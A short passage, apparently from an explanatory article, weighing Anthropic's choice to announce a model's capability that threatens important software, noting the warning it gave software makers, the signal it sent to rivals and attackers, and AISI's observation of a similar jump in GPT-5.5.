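Anthropic could have hidden more by using the model internally and telling nobody, but then the makers of important software would have had no warning that similar models were coming. The announcement also told rival developers and attackers that the ability was within reach. They would probably have learned this soon anyway, because AISI saw a comparable jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that same month.
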